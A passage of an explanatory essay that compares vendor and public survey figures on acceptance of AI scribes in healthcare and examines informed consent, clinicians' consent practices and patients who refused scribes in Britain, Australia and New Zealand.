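The mistake goes beyond confusing who answered the survey, because a percentage of clinicians can't be converted into a percentage of patients. Suppose ten GPs each have 1,000 patients, 600 of whom are happy with AI. All ten could truthfully say that their patients are open to it, so the survey result would be 100% even though 40% of the patients were not happy with it.

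Clinicians also see a misleading sample of reactions. Patients may not want to object to something their doctor has just suggested, and those who don't know about the software can't object. In the Healthwatch poll, nearly 90% of respondents who'd had an appointment in the past year weren't aware of a scribe being used, though many of their clinicians presumably weren't using one.

Surveys of the British public show less enthusiasm. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) is especially helpful because the charity put the same questions to about 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 NHS staff in 2025. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,093 adults.

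| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are patients open to AI in their care? | Clinicians in Heidi's global survey | 75% say yes |
| Are patients positive about AI in their care? | NHS staff in Heidi's survey | 70% say yes |
| Do you support AI for patient care, such as diagnosis? | NHS staff, Health Foundation | 80% support |
| The same | Public, Health Foundation | 54% support, 33% don't |
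| Do you support AI for administration? | Public, Health Foundation | 66% support, 24% don't |
| Do you support the plan to introduce AI scribes? | Public, Healthwatch | 38% support, 37% oppose |
| Are you comfortable with a scribe that records and summarises? | Public, Healthwatch | 45% comfortable |
| How would you feel about a GP using a chatbot in a consultation? | Public with no known experience of it, King's College London | 24% comfortable, 55% uncomfortable |

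The public's 54% support for AI in patient care is the figure most comparable to the NHS staff's 70%. Staff were much keener than the public when they answered for themselves, so they may assume that patients share their enthusiasm. The figures for scribes, Heidi's main product, are lower still. More people strongly opposed the scribe plan (21%) than strongly favoured it (11%).

Heidi's claim looks better if "open to" means only "not opposed". About 67% of the public didn't oppose AI in patient care, and 63% didn't oppose the scribe plan, counting people who were neutral or unsure. Among the 171 people in the King's College London survey who knew that a clinician had used a chatbot in their consultation, 54% were comfortable with it. The experience may have reassured them, or clinicians may mostly mention chatbots to patients who seem likely to approve. These surveys are all British, however,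 and Australians were the largest group in Heidi's sample.

The public's conditions for accepting AI are clearer than its overall opinion of it. In the Healthwatch poll, 81% wanted clinicians to tell them about a scribe and ask for consent. 69% would feel more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the note, which is the check clinicians find hardest to do well. The Health Foundation found that people preferred a human check on AI output to faster test results by 70% to 30%.

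### What consent requires

Consent to a recording means little unless the patient understands what she is agreeing to, can refuse without losing out, and agrees before the recording starts. In Britain, the NHS doesn't have to obtain opt-in consent for an AI scribe used in direct care, although clinicians should tell patients about it. Information Age reports that the Australian GP college's latest practice standards ban recording without explicit consent.

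When a GP asks, "I use AI to help with my notes, is that all right?", a patient might think the GP means something like a spellchecker. To make a real choice, she needs to know that the software records the whole conversation and that a company processes the recording, as well as roughly where it goes and how long the company keeps it. She also needs to know that the GP can switch the software off and that refusing won't affect her treatment. One person told Healthwatch that their father had thought he would be talking to another doctor, not to a device that takes notes.

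That explanation takes perhaps a minute, which cuts into the few minutes a day the software is meant to save. Elizabeth Deveny, who heads the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, told AusDoc that quick verbal consent at the start isn't enough, because patients may not want to spend their appointment asking questions. Healthwatch recommends telling patients when they book. This seems better, since patients have time to think and the doctor only has to ask a short question.

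The most detailed figures on what clinicians do come from New Zealand. *Using AI scribes in New Zealand primary care consultations* (Ballantyne, Style and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 197 GPs and other primary care staff in February and March 2024. Of those who had used a scribe and answered the question, 59% said they asked patients for consent. Only 66% had read the product's terms and conditions, so about a third could not have explained them properly to patients.

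Clinicians who did ask for consent mostly used one or two sentences, and what they said about data security varied widely. Some told patients that the software stored no information, and one compared the risk to that of using Gmail. The survey is small, its respondents chose to take part, and nearly all the users had tried Nabla. It also dates from the first weeks after Heidi launched its scribe, so habits may have improved. But the clinicians were describing their own behaviour, and people don't usually exaggerate how often they fail to ask for consent.

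One respondent predicted that scribes would become so common that nobody would need to ask patients' permission, just as doctors don't ask before using a computer. The comparison is weak because a patient can see the computer and knows the doctor types into it, but she can't see a microphone that is already on, and it captures things the doctor would never have typed.

### Patients who weren't asked and patients who refused

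In AusDoc's *Is a patient backlash brewing against GPs who use AI scribes?*, Deveny describes Australian patients who found out by accident that a scribe was running. Nobody had discussed it with them, and some practices relied on a sign in the waiting room. Digital Rights Watch found that fewer than 7% of the medical providers that used scribes mentioned them in their privacy policies.

The best documented refusal of an AI scribe is by Kobi Leins, an expert in AI governance. Information Age's *Kobi refused a doctor's AI. She was told to go elsewhere* reports that in 2025 she declined the use of a scribe at her child's specialist appointment. She had reviewed that product in her work and didn't want her child's data "anywhere near" it. The practice replied that the specialist's workload made timely assessments impossible without AI transcription, and that she could look for another provider.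 It cancelled the appointment and refunded her deposit.

The practice was probably within its rights. Australian clinicians can decline to see a patient except in an emergency, as long as they help the patient find care elsewhere. Ahpra had already said that practitioners need informed consent before they record, but it did not comment on whether they should take notes in the usual way for a patient who refuses.

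In *Regulators must step in to protect patients from AI Scribes* (May 2026), Digital Rights Watch condemned a Melbourne clinic that would not let new patients see a psychiatrist if they declined its scribe. Psychiatric patients have unusually strong reasons to fear being recorded, and Healthwatch's figures on mental health suggest that many would.

The documented disputes in New Zealand are about whether patients had any say in the use of AI scribes. Digital Rights Watch reports that people took complaints about scribes to the country's Privacy Commissioner in 2026. The commissioner's response could matter well beyond those cases, because every public emergency department there has Heidi's scribe and patients who need urgent care can't look for another provider.

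When a specialist insists on using an AI scribe, a family that has waited eight months for an appointment, or lives four hours from the next clinic, doesn't really have a choice. Its agreement is weak evidence that it is comfortable with AI. Doctors who insist on a scribe can argue that if the software lets a specialist see more children, each patient who refuses takes time from others on the waiting list, and that nobody has a right to dictate how a doctor writes notes. But this assumes that the family can go to another specialist.

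The time scribes save also seems too small to justify turning away patients who refuse them. Rotenstein and colleagues found that even heavy users of scribes saved about 27 minutes in a full day of appointments. If one patient in ten refused, writing those notes without a scribe would take the doctor about three extra minutes a day.
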